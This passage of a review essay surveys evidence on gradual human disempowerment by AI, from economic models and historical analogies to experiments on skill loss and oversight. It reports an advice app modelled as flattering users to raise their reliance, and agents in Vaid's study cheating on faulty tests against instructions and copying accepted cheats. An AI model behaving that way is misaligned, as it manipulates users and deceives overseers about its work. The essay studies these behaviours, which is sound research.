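Human-run wealth never falls and more than triples in 30 years, but its share of total wealth drops below half after 16 years and keeps falling.

The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If AI-run businesses grew by 5% a year instead of 25%, they would need about 308 years to overtake the human-run ones. People earning 4% would also want to move their money to where it could earn 25%, so a gap of 21 percentage points couldn't last for decades unless something stopped them, such as the private markets that Trammell and Patel describe.

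Who owns the AI-run businesses matters even more. If ordinary people own all of them through their pension funds, people's wealth after 20 years is 642 units instead of 208, and nobody has lost any share, although savers who can't replace the managers would still have little control. If a thousand founders own them, everyone else loses share to those founders, who are still people. The table shows humanity as a whole losing its share of wealth only if the businesses belong to AI systems, or to companies and trusts that no person can direct.

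A tax could change the result as well. Suppose a government takes 5% of AI-run wealth at the end of each year and gives it to people, who add it to their own businesses. The human-run share then never falls below about 30%, because the transfers grow along with the AI-run wealth. But the tax would be hard to collect. Trammell and Patel point out that owners can move capital abroad simply by reinvesting their returns there. If an owner starts with equal holdings in two countries and reinvests all returns in the low-tax one, they will have twice as much there as in the other after around a decade at a 5% return. At the 25% return in the illustration, it takes less than two years.

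### Whether property would protect people

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argues that people could live on legally protected property, as retirees do. A retired teacher can draw a pension without producing anything or knowing what the fund buys. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a similar future, in which humanity is a "rentier class" living off an AI economy. Millidge accepts that this is possible and thinks it may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't expect it to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own all the capital at the beginning.

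The retired teacher is a good example of someone who lives well without being needed. But her pension is safer than it would be in an AI economy, because the workers who support her expect to retire under the same rules, while AI systems would not grow old and need pensions themselves. She may also depend on a state pension as much as on property, and few people could live on property alone. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, on the forum LessWrong, notes that 7% of American tax returns include rental income, and that most of those people couldn't live on it.

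AI systems might have their own reasons to respect human property. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the rights of adult humans, including the rights to own themselves and make contracts. If they held property under the same law as people, they would have some reason to want courts to enforce that law. But the AI-run wealth in the illustration would then belong to AI systems, which is the worst case for people's share. People might keep their 308 units securely but have 7% of the total.

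One LessWrong commenter agrees with nearly all of Millidge's points and thinks disempowerment is probably inevitable but not necessarily bad. Nothing in the economic models contradicts this view, because they track wages and wealth and don't cover whether people should be in charge.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human labour. They argue that people may hold real power because they can destroy things, as well as because they are needed to produce them, and that AI could spread this destructive power widely. With some imagination, a society could give everyone enough destructive power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. This is an ingenious answer to Millidge, but it is worrying because a population dangerous enough to command respect probably includes a few people who would do the damage anyway.

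Barnett and Millidge disagree about law and politics more than economics. Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Trammell and Patel all assume that owners collect what their capital earns, minus any tax. If owners can't enforce their claims, none of the income results shows how well people would live.

### An adviser that can only talk

People can lose control of their own decisions without losing any money. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI system that can only give advice, which its user is always free to ignore. Oberman argues that even this system may not be safe, because the user's reliance on the advice can grow with every conversation, and the adviser's own messages can increase that reliance.

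The model measures what the person loses as

Dis = V(alone) − E[V(reliant)]

The terms mean the following:

- *V(alone)* is how much the person could achieve with no adviser, starting from their original situation and judged by their original goals.
- *V(reliant)* is how much they can expect to achieve from now on, judged by the same goals, given their present situation, how far they rely on the adviser and what it actually tells them. They still do their best whenever they act on their own.
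- *E* stands for the average over chance events.
- *Dis*, for disempowerment, is the difference. It is negative if the adviser has made the person better off.

Reliance, written ε, is the fraction of occasions on which the person does what the adviser recommends.

Suppose a man wants to walk to work because it keeps him healthy. A day when he walks is worth 1 to him, and a day when he takes the bus is worth 0. Left alone, he walks every day, but his travel app always recommends the bus. If he follows it on 19% of days, his expected value falls from 1 to 0.81 a day. This is a loss of 0.19 a day, or 19 missed walks over 100 working days.

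The app can raise his reliance by sending a message that flatters him or makes him feel dependent. In Oberman's example, each such message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to total reliance. The first raises his reliance, ε, from 0 to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19.

The app sends these messages because its reward is the user's approval. A flattering message is slightly less useful than a straight answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 units today. But it also raises the user's reliance on the app by 0.1, and because users who rely on the app rate it more highly, this raises approval by 0.1 on every later day. Whether the total reward rises depends on how much future approval counts. If each day counts half as much as the day before, all the later days together count as much as today (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1), so the gain exactly equals the loss. If each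 day counts 0.45 times as much as the day before, the app never flatters. At 0.55, it flatters exactly twice, after which the man takes the bus on 19% of days and the app gives him only straight answers.

The app's reward is the same in both cases, and only how far ahead it plans differs. Oberman concludes that safety depends on how long a system remembers its users as well as on its training objective. In another example, flattery works more slowly and the app gives more weight to later rewards. If its memory of the user resets after every 15 exchanges, flattering him is never worthwhile for the app, but if it resets after every 16, flattery becomes worthwhile. With no reset, the formulas imply that the app would send 64 flattering messages and eventually guide about 47% of his decisions.

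A safety check at launch would miss all this, because the man's reliance on the app starts at zero and no single message has much effect. A fixed limit on reliance restricts how much control he can lose from then on, and regular resets can remove the incentive to flatter him. Neither reverses what has already happened. If the app persuades him to move to a house 20 miles from his office, he still can't walk to work after he deletes it.

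If the app acts in the man's interest and always recommends walking, he walks every day and loses nothing, even if he follows its advice 19% of the time. But because the app could start recommending the bus tomorrow, he is guaranteed to walk on only 81% of days. Oberman tracks this guarantee separately and connects it with Pettit's idea that a master who never interferes can still dominate someone. The model thus separates how well a person fares from how much control he has, which measures of wages and wealth can't do.

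Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature and chose the numbers for clarity, not to estimate how real people behave. Several assumptions matter more than the numbers. One is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, which is realistic for a system that can write any text. Another is that reliance makes users more approving, since otherwise the adviser has no incentive to encourage it.

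The model's least realistic assumption is that a person either follows the advice or acts as if he had never read it. People also learn from advice they reject. A man who sees the app recommend the bus may guess that it will rain, take an umbrella and walk anyway. The assumption therefore makes the model too pessimistic about users who think for themselves.

The model is too optimistic in other ways. The man's goals never change, so the app can't talk him out of wanting to walk. His ability to manage alone never declines either. Oberman notes that lost skills would cause a further loss that neither limits nor resets would prevent. Somebody outside the relationship also has to enforce any limit on reliance, and the officials who do so may be taking advice from AI systems themselves.

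## What history shows about losing power and regaining it

Some governments already get a large income from selling oil, which takes few workers to produce, so that income hardly depends on their citizens' work. Political scientists call governments that live largely on such income from abroad "rentier states", and Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what happens when rulers need people less. If rulers serve people because they need them, oil money should make a government less democratic, and losing the money should make it more so. Researchers have tested both predictions using democracy scores, which cover whether people can criticise their rulers and vote them out. The scores are therefore a fair measure of control, but they don't measure much of how well people live.

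### Oil money and democracy

The political scientist Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then compared democracy scores five years later, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each country was at the start. Countries with more oil had lower scores. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were around 45% of GDP.

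Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. We would expect this difference if people's power depends on being needed, because farming employs many people and mostly pays private growers, while an oil field employs few people and mostly pays the state.

Ross also tried to explain how oil has this effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and controlling for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Government spending, some of which buys political support, accounted for about 7%, and military spending for about 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained, although his measures were rough. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, so people seemed to react to a tax rise immediately or not at all.

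The study's weak point is that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history. Economists often deal with this by using "country fixed effects", which essentially compare each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a much longer dataset, going back to 1800, and used fixed effects throughout. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and in some tests it was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, one at a time, and judged that resource wealth might have harmed democracy in only eight.

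Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, so researchers could learn very little from more than half of the period. Foreign companies then kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After that, oil producers and other countries diverged.

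| Chance each year of becoming democratic | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

At the later rates, a country with little oil would have a 53% chance of becoming democratic over twenty years, compared with 27% for one with over $100 of oil per person and 14% for one with over $500.

Andersen and Ross also pointed out a mistake in the study of 53 countries. Most oil states did become a little more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so the small gains in oil states don't show that oil helped.

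This part of their reply is convincing. Their choice of 1980 as the turning point is shakier, because they already knew the history when they chose it and the size of the effect depends on it. An extra $2,600 or so of oil per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the turning point is 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is 1984. They also admit that they lack the data to prove that nationalisation was the cause. Even on their figures, oil explains only about 3% of the variation over time in oil producers' democracy scores after 1984.

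*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), a meta-analysis, found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, which varied noticeably with region and institutions. According to *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), it covered 29 studies and 246 estimates. But combining studies can't remove a fault that most of them share. Authoritarian governments often leave gaps in their statistics, so studies that drop incomplete cases end up with an unusually democratic set of countries.

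Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still have no consensus on the theory. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they conclude that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics in the way the theory suggests, though Guyana began pumping oil only in 2019, and a few years is a short time to judge by.

The evidence is strongest for one part of the theory, that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Ross found that between 1960 and 2008 no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became democratic. Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear, and some studies find that it makes them more stable. In Ross's earlier model, a new $10 billion-a-year oil field lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points out of 10 if its income per person is $800, but by only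 0.16 if it is $8,000. Norway exported more fuel for its size in 1995 than Iran had in 1983, and remained a democracy. This is mildly encouraging for rich democracies that might one day live on taxes from AI companies, although they might not need their people's work, as Norway still does.

Oil states also show that people can lose influence and still live well. Kuwait and Nigeria relied almost equally on fuel exports in the 1990s, but Kuwaiti citizens had free health care and secure government jobs, while most Nigerians were poor. Kuwait has far more oil per person, so this isn't a fair comparison of how generous the two governments were. Still, a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may look after them well, if only to prevent dissent.

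Kuwait's merchants came close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Before oil, the ruling family relied on them for revenue and had to listen to them. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to this class. The merchants had little reason to complain about money, because the rulers let them grow rich on trade and contracts. Kuwait later gained an elected parliament with some real powers, but its emirs have suspended it three times, most recently in 2024.

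### When the oil runs down

Oil fields eventually decline, so researchers can also study whether people regain power once a government needs them again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked after 1960 and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic.

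Many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades, so the raw count exaggerates the effect. Relative to the general trend, scores in these 36 countries rose by about 9 points out of 100 within 15 years. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 for the larger producers among them, although there were only six of those.

Events also happened in roughly the order the theory predicts. Government revenue started falling a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests grew and elections became more competitive over six or seven years, and governments didn't respond with more violence. But the recovery was only partial. Countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries that produced no oil, and after the peak they mostly just stopped falling further behind.

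This is the best available evidence that people can regain influence over a government that had stopped depending on them. But falling oil production had already weakened that government. People living under a state funded by AI companies couldn't expect the same help, because AI systems don't become depleted as oil fields do.

### Taxpayers and soldiers

The older evidence for the claim comes from European kings who needed money for war. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, partly by reviving old levies that didn't require its consent. In 1640 he had to recall Parliament because he couldn't afford to fight the Scots, and its members used the opportunity to limit his powers. According to research by Laurie Brand that Ross cites, something similar happened in Jordan in the 1980s, when a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led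 to greater demands for representation.

But rulers have also taxed people for long periods without giving them a say. French kings went almost 175 years without calling the Estates-General, their national assembly. Throughout that time they taxed peasants heavily and largely spared the nobles, who could have made more trouble. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist and another critic whom Ross quotes, finds little evidence that taxation in the region led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

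Governments have often extended the vote when they needed soldiers. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, with a lower age limit for those who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues think dictators' need for an educated population in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy there two generations later.

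These examples are suggestive, but others point the other way. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men and gave them no real choice in elections. In Ross's data, countries with a larger share of their workers in the armed forces moved less towards democracy between 1985 and 1995 than others did. One possible reason is that some governments need a big army to control their own population, so the soldiers have the leverage.

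Slavery is an even more serious problem for the claim. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, yet treated them with great cruelty. Today migrant workers outnumber citizens in Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, whose economies would stop without them, yet they have very few political rights. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate without suffering too much. Slave owners could whip people who refused, and Gulf employers can send workers home and hire others.

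Rulers' need for people therefore doesn't fully explain why they serve them. Being needed gives people some bargaining power, but how much they can do with it depends on organisation, law and the threat of revolt. People might also keep some influence after machines take over their work, if they had already secured it in other ways.

### Rulers who kept their titles

Powerful people have sometimes lost control so gradually that they kept their formal position for decades afterwards. The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their mayor of the palace at first managed the royal household. Several kings came to the throne as children, and the mayors took charge of appointments, land grants and the army. After the mayor Pippin of Herstal defeated his rivals in 687, his family dominated the kingdom.

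Einhard, Charlemagne's courtier and biographer, described the last Merovingians as kings in name only. They sat on the throne with their long hair and beards, gave ambassadors the answers others had taught them, and lived on a single modest estate. When the king died in 737, Charles Martel, the mayor of the palace, governed for four years without replacing him. But Einhard had good reason to exaggerate, since he served the family that had taken the crown. Court records show that around 700, one of the later kings was still deciding cases against relatives of Charles's father, Pippin, who was then mayor.

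The mayors kept the kings for 64 years after 687 because they needed the royal name. An earlier mayor had tried to put his own son on the throne in the 650s, and the attempt ended in the mayor's death. In 751 Pippin the Short found another source of legitimacy in the pope. He asked whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope answered that the title should go to whoever held the power. Pippin took the crown and sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery, and the family never regained the throne.

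Several Indian rulers lost their independence by paying someone else to defend them. In 1764 the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, defeated the ruler of Awadh, a rich northern state. He then made an alliance with the Company and agreed to pay for its troops to protect him, and the bill kept growing. In 1801 the Company made his successor disband most of the state's own army and give up about half of its territory in place of the payments. In 1819, with the Company's encouragement, the next ruler took the grander title of king. The Company annexed the rest of Awadh in 1856 and sent the last king, Wajid Ali Shah, to Calcutta. He lived there in comfort on a large pension, with his musicians and a private zoo, until he died in 1887.

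The Company's subjects often did far worse than the rulers it displaced. In Bengal, it took over tax collection in 1765, while the local ruler kept his title and a shrinking allowance. A famine followed in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor there in 1772, estimated that the famine killed at least a third of the inhabitants, though many modern historians think the toll was lower. He also reported that the Company collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Its directors answered to shareholders in London, whose dividends depended on that money.

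An attempt to restore Awadh came close to success. In 1857 much of the Company's Indian army mutinied, including many soldiers from Awadh, and rebels in the capital, Lucknow, crowned the exiled king's young son. British forces retook the city in 1858, and the royal family never regained its kingdom. Indians regained self-government in 1947, after decades of organised strikes, boycotts and refusals to pay tax. British rule had always relied on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so campaigners had labour and taxes to withhold.

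Both cases began with battles, so neither was wholly peaceful. But they show that a title can mean little once somebody else controls the army and the revenue. The people who took over wanted land, money and status, which AI systems might not want.

### Three systems that governments withdrew

Governments have also handed decisions to automated systems and then taken them back. When the pandemic stopped England's school exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. The model relied mainly on each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils, so a brilliant pupil at a weak school could get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly. For very small classes, it used the teachers' proposed grades instead, which favoured private schools. When 18-year-olds received their results on 13 August, they learned that the model had lowered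 about 39% of the grades their teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model's grades four days later.

Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and parents, head teachers and members of the governing party joined in. Scotland had already abandoned a similar model. On 17 August the government let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher. By then universities had rejected some applicants and filled their places, and about 15,000 students turned out to have met the terms of their first-choice offer. Ministers could reverse the decision so quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file. Those grades were also flawed, because they were much more generous than exam results in earlier years.

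The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, lasted much longer. From 2014, a law let the government combine records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. It used the system in a few mostly poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and a trade union and two well-known writers joined them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

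The harm is hard to measure because the government didn't tell residents individually that it had searched their records. SyRI was easy to withdraw in practice, since fraud investigators had other methods and no service depended on it. But the court had stopped only that one system, and in December 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a broader data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI".

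Australia's Robodebt did the most damage. From 2016 the government used software to compare what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits while earning nothing. The software spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government demanded repayment, and she had to prove that she didn't owe the money.

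From early 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that debts based on averaged income alone had no legal basis. The department didn't contest those rulings in open court and kept pursuing everyone else, partly because the government had already counted the savings in its budget. Legal aid lawyers then brought test cases in the federal court, and in November 2019 the government conceded one of them and stopped relying on averaged income alone. In May 2020 it announced refunds, which it could make because it had records of what it had taken. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. A royal commission later heard evidence connecting the scheme with suicides, which no refund could reverse.

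The English pupils had large advantages over the Australians. They received their results on the same morning, could easily compare them, and had parents and teachers to speak for them. The Australians on benefits opened their letters alone, at different times, and many assumed that the mistake was theirs. How quickly a government gave way seems to have depended less on the size of the harm than on how easily people could see it and organise. In the other two countries, it took independent courts, which didn't rely on the system they were judging, to make the government give way.

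### What past rulers still needed

The rulers in all of these cases still needed other people. Oil states need soldiers, officials and drilling crews. The mayors of the palace needed Frankish nobles to fight for them, and the East India Company nearly lost northern India when its soldiers rebelled. History therefore can't show what happens when those in power need almost nobody, the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. The effects of oil could be a mild version of that situation, or they could be a poor guide to it, because an AI economy might produce enough to keep everyone comfortable at very little cost.

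The withdrawn systems were small, and each did one job that people could do another way the next day. People would have no such alternative for a power grid that only an AI system can run. The width of railway tracks may be a better precedent. Jedlička, who uses such comparisons to notice patterns, not to make forecasts, describes how an act of Parliament settled a fight between rival British gauges in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War and then largely adopted the same standard. Most railways in both countries still use it. Nobody has to defend the standard gauge by force, because changing it would mean replacing the tracks and the trains together.

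The three systems also harmed people in ways they noticed. A pupil lost a university place and a pensioner's daughter received a bill for money she didn't owe, so people had reason to go to court or protest outside a ministry. If the systems had worked well, hardly anyone would have asked for them to be withdrawn, and the government's ability to withdraw them would have gone untested.

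## What controlled experiments show

Governments were able to withdraw the exam model, SyRI and Robodebt because someone noticed the mistakes and someone still knew how to manage without the software. Experiments can test whether people who work with AI keep these two abilities. Researchers randomly give AI to some participants and not others, then compare how the groups perform. They can also study the AI systems themselves, for instance by having them choose between human and AI work or learn from one another.

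### Working without AI again

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, in which nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths. Some worked without AI, some used a GPT-4 tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. KQED's news report on the trial, *kids who use chatgpt as a study assistant do worse on tests*, gives the scores. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems correctly, and those with the hints solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints did about as well as that group.

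The practice results were therefore a poor guide to what pupils had learned. An employer who looks only at finished work could be misled in the same way, because the work may improve while the workers learn less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 people, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work. A likely reason is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer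 with AI ran into only one.

The AI group gained little in return. All 26 finished both programs within the 35-minute limit, while four people in the other group did not, but the AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered a lot. Four programmers let the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others let it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer than the four who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more with or without AI.

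The session took about an hour, whereas people usually build skills over months or years, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that do a whole task by themselves, since a chatbot at least makes people think of a question. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Their early trials also showed how hard it can be to get people to work without AI. In one, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still used it despite stricter warnings.

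Both the school trial and the programming trial measured never-skilling, in which novices don't acquire a skill, the problem named in the title of The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Deskilling, in which experts lose a skill, is harder to study in a short trial, and the evidence for it comes largely from clinics and firms. If AI ran a power grid for twenty years, never-skilling would be the more lasting problem, because the old operators would retire anyway.

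In a newer experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, and then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who are struggling are more likely to ask, which may explain part of this. People also asked more often when help cost less, which suggests that reliance will grow as AI gets cheaper.

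A much longer study suggests that people don't have to learn less when they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate reliance on AI. Ordinary users who showed more of this pattern tended to improve more slowly, but this wasn't true of users linked to teams for the top student contests. Those contests ban AI, so they may select people who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practising. But this wasn't an experiment, and the two groups probably differed in many other ways.

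*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled trials repeatedly find that AI can improve people's work while they use it but leave their unaided ability unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how the AI helps. For example, Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but could no longer do it once they lost access.

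The trials are fairly good evidence that people who let AI do their work learn less from it. An AI tutor that holds back the answers seems to prevent most of this loss. But schools have more reason than firms to buy such a tutor, because schools want their pupils to learn and firms mostly want the work finished quickly.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can supervise an AI system for long when it does a job they can't do themselves. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day gets tired, stops paying attention, and gradually loses the skills needed to judge those actions. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is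 to step in when it fails.

Experiments support the part of this argument that concerns missed mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking a problem the system didn't mention. Doctors can follow wrong advice even in their own field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case of overlooking, in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident in code that contained hidden defects because they ran general checks and didn't look for evidence that would have revealed a fault.

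Explanations from an AI don't necessarily help. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate than when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence level. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, people also take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is correct.

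*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations do reduce people's reliance on wrong answers when checking an answer is much easier than solving the problem. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute. Many of the decisions that matter most for control, such as a twenty-year economic policy, can't be checked so easily.

A good overseer must also accept correct work. Someone who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless, so the better experiments count both the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject. Oversight can also take more work than a system's accuracy would suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To make them equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, so a buyer who compared only accuracy could easily choose the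 system that needs about a third more checking.

In experiments, making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, although early evidence suggests that people don't like it. It also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, and it works only if the overseers can still do the task. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the overseer finds them. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

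Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers could also make the AI worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If overseers approve whatever is short and confident, the training will reward short, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The advice app in Oberman's model encourages reliance for much the same reason. The loop Mitchell and colleagues describe is believable, but they don't test it.

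Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to AI agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine only finds pages for people to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often faster than they can follow. This is reasonable, but their evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for missed mistakes. Some of the evidence for lasting damage comes from people's own reports of boredom or distraction. They also cite a study that recorded weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI, but this doesn't show that anyone lost an ability, because an easier task may require less of the brain.

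### Whether AI systems prefer AI-written text

In Critch's "production web", automated companies come to prefer dealing with one another. Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) tested a small part of this idea in *AI–AI bias*. They had five AI models choose between a person's description and a model's description of the same item. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human advert to a list of facts, from which the models wrote new adverts.

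Thirteen research assistants also chose between some of the pairs without knowing which text the AI had written. In most cases the models chose the AI's text much more often than people did, which suggests that better writing does not fully explain the models' preference.

| AI-written text | Humans chose it | AI models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Product adverts by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
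| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product adverts by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The models also tended to choose a text because of its position. The researchers showed every pair in both orders to balance this out, but the habit can still mask a preference, so the true preference may be stronger than the table shows. Suppose a model picks whichever text comes first in 80% of cases, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the rest. Overall, it will choose the AI's text only 58% of the time (half of the 80%, plus 90% of the remaining 20%).

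Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favours its own writing. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than one would otherwise expect, which is too little to distinguish from chance. If the true figure had been 5 points, the analysis would almost certainly have detected it. So the models seem to prefer a similar style, with no special preference for their own text.

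A shared taste could still harm people. If AI assistants do most of the shopping, a potter who writes her own adverts will lose sales to one who pays for an AI to write them. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". But the potter can avoid most of the harm by using a chatbot, and she would still be selling her own pots. The experiment found a bias against human prose, which is much weaker than a refusal to trade with humans. Both texts in each pair described the same item, so it isn't clear that a model would choose a worse pot because of a better advert.

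The comparison with people is also weak, because only six human assistants judged each kind of text. Laurito and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. The models they tested are several generations old.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test an AI model on its own before releasing it. This is a good precaution if the model behaves much the same in a group, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that it may not. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate working session of an AI model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model.

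Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could therefore pass all the tests only by breaking the rules.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see one another's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

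In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not end it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. They may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, and they often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their actions. A cheat also shows them how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats as well.

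Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. After three rounds, the share who cheated had risen from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% where they posted warnings. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In a smaller team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record didn't say.

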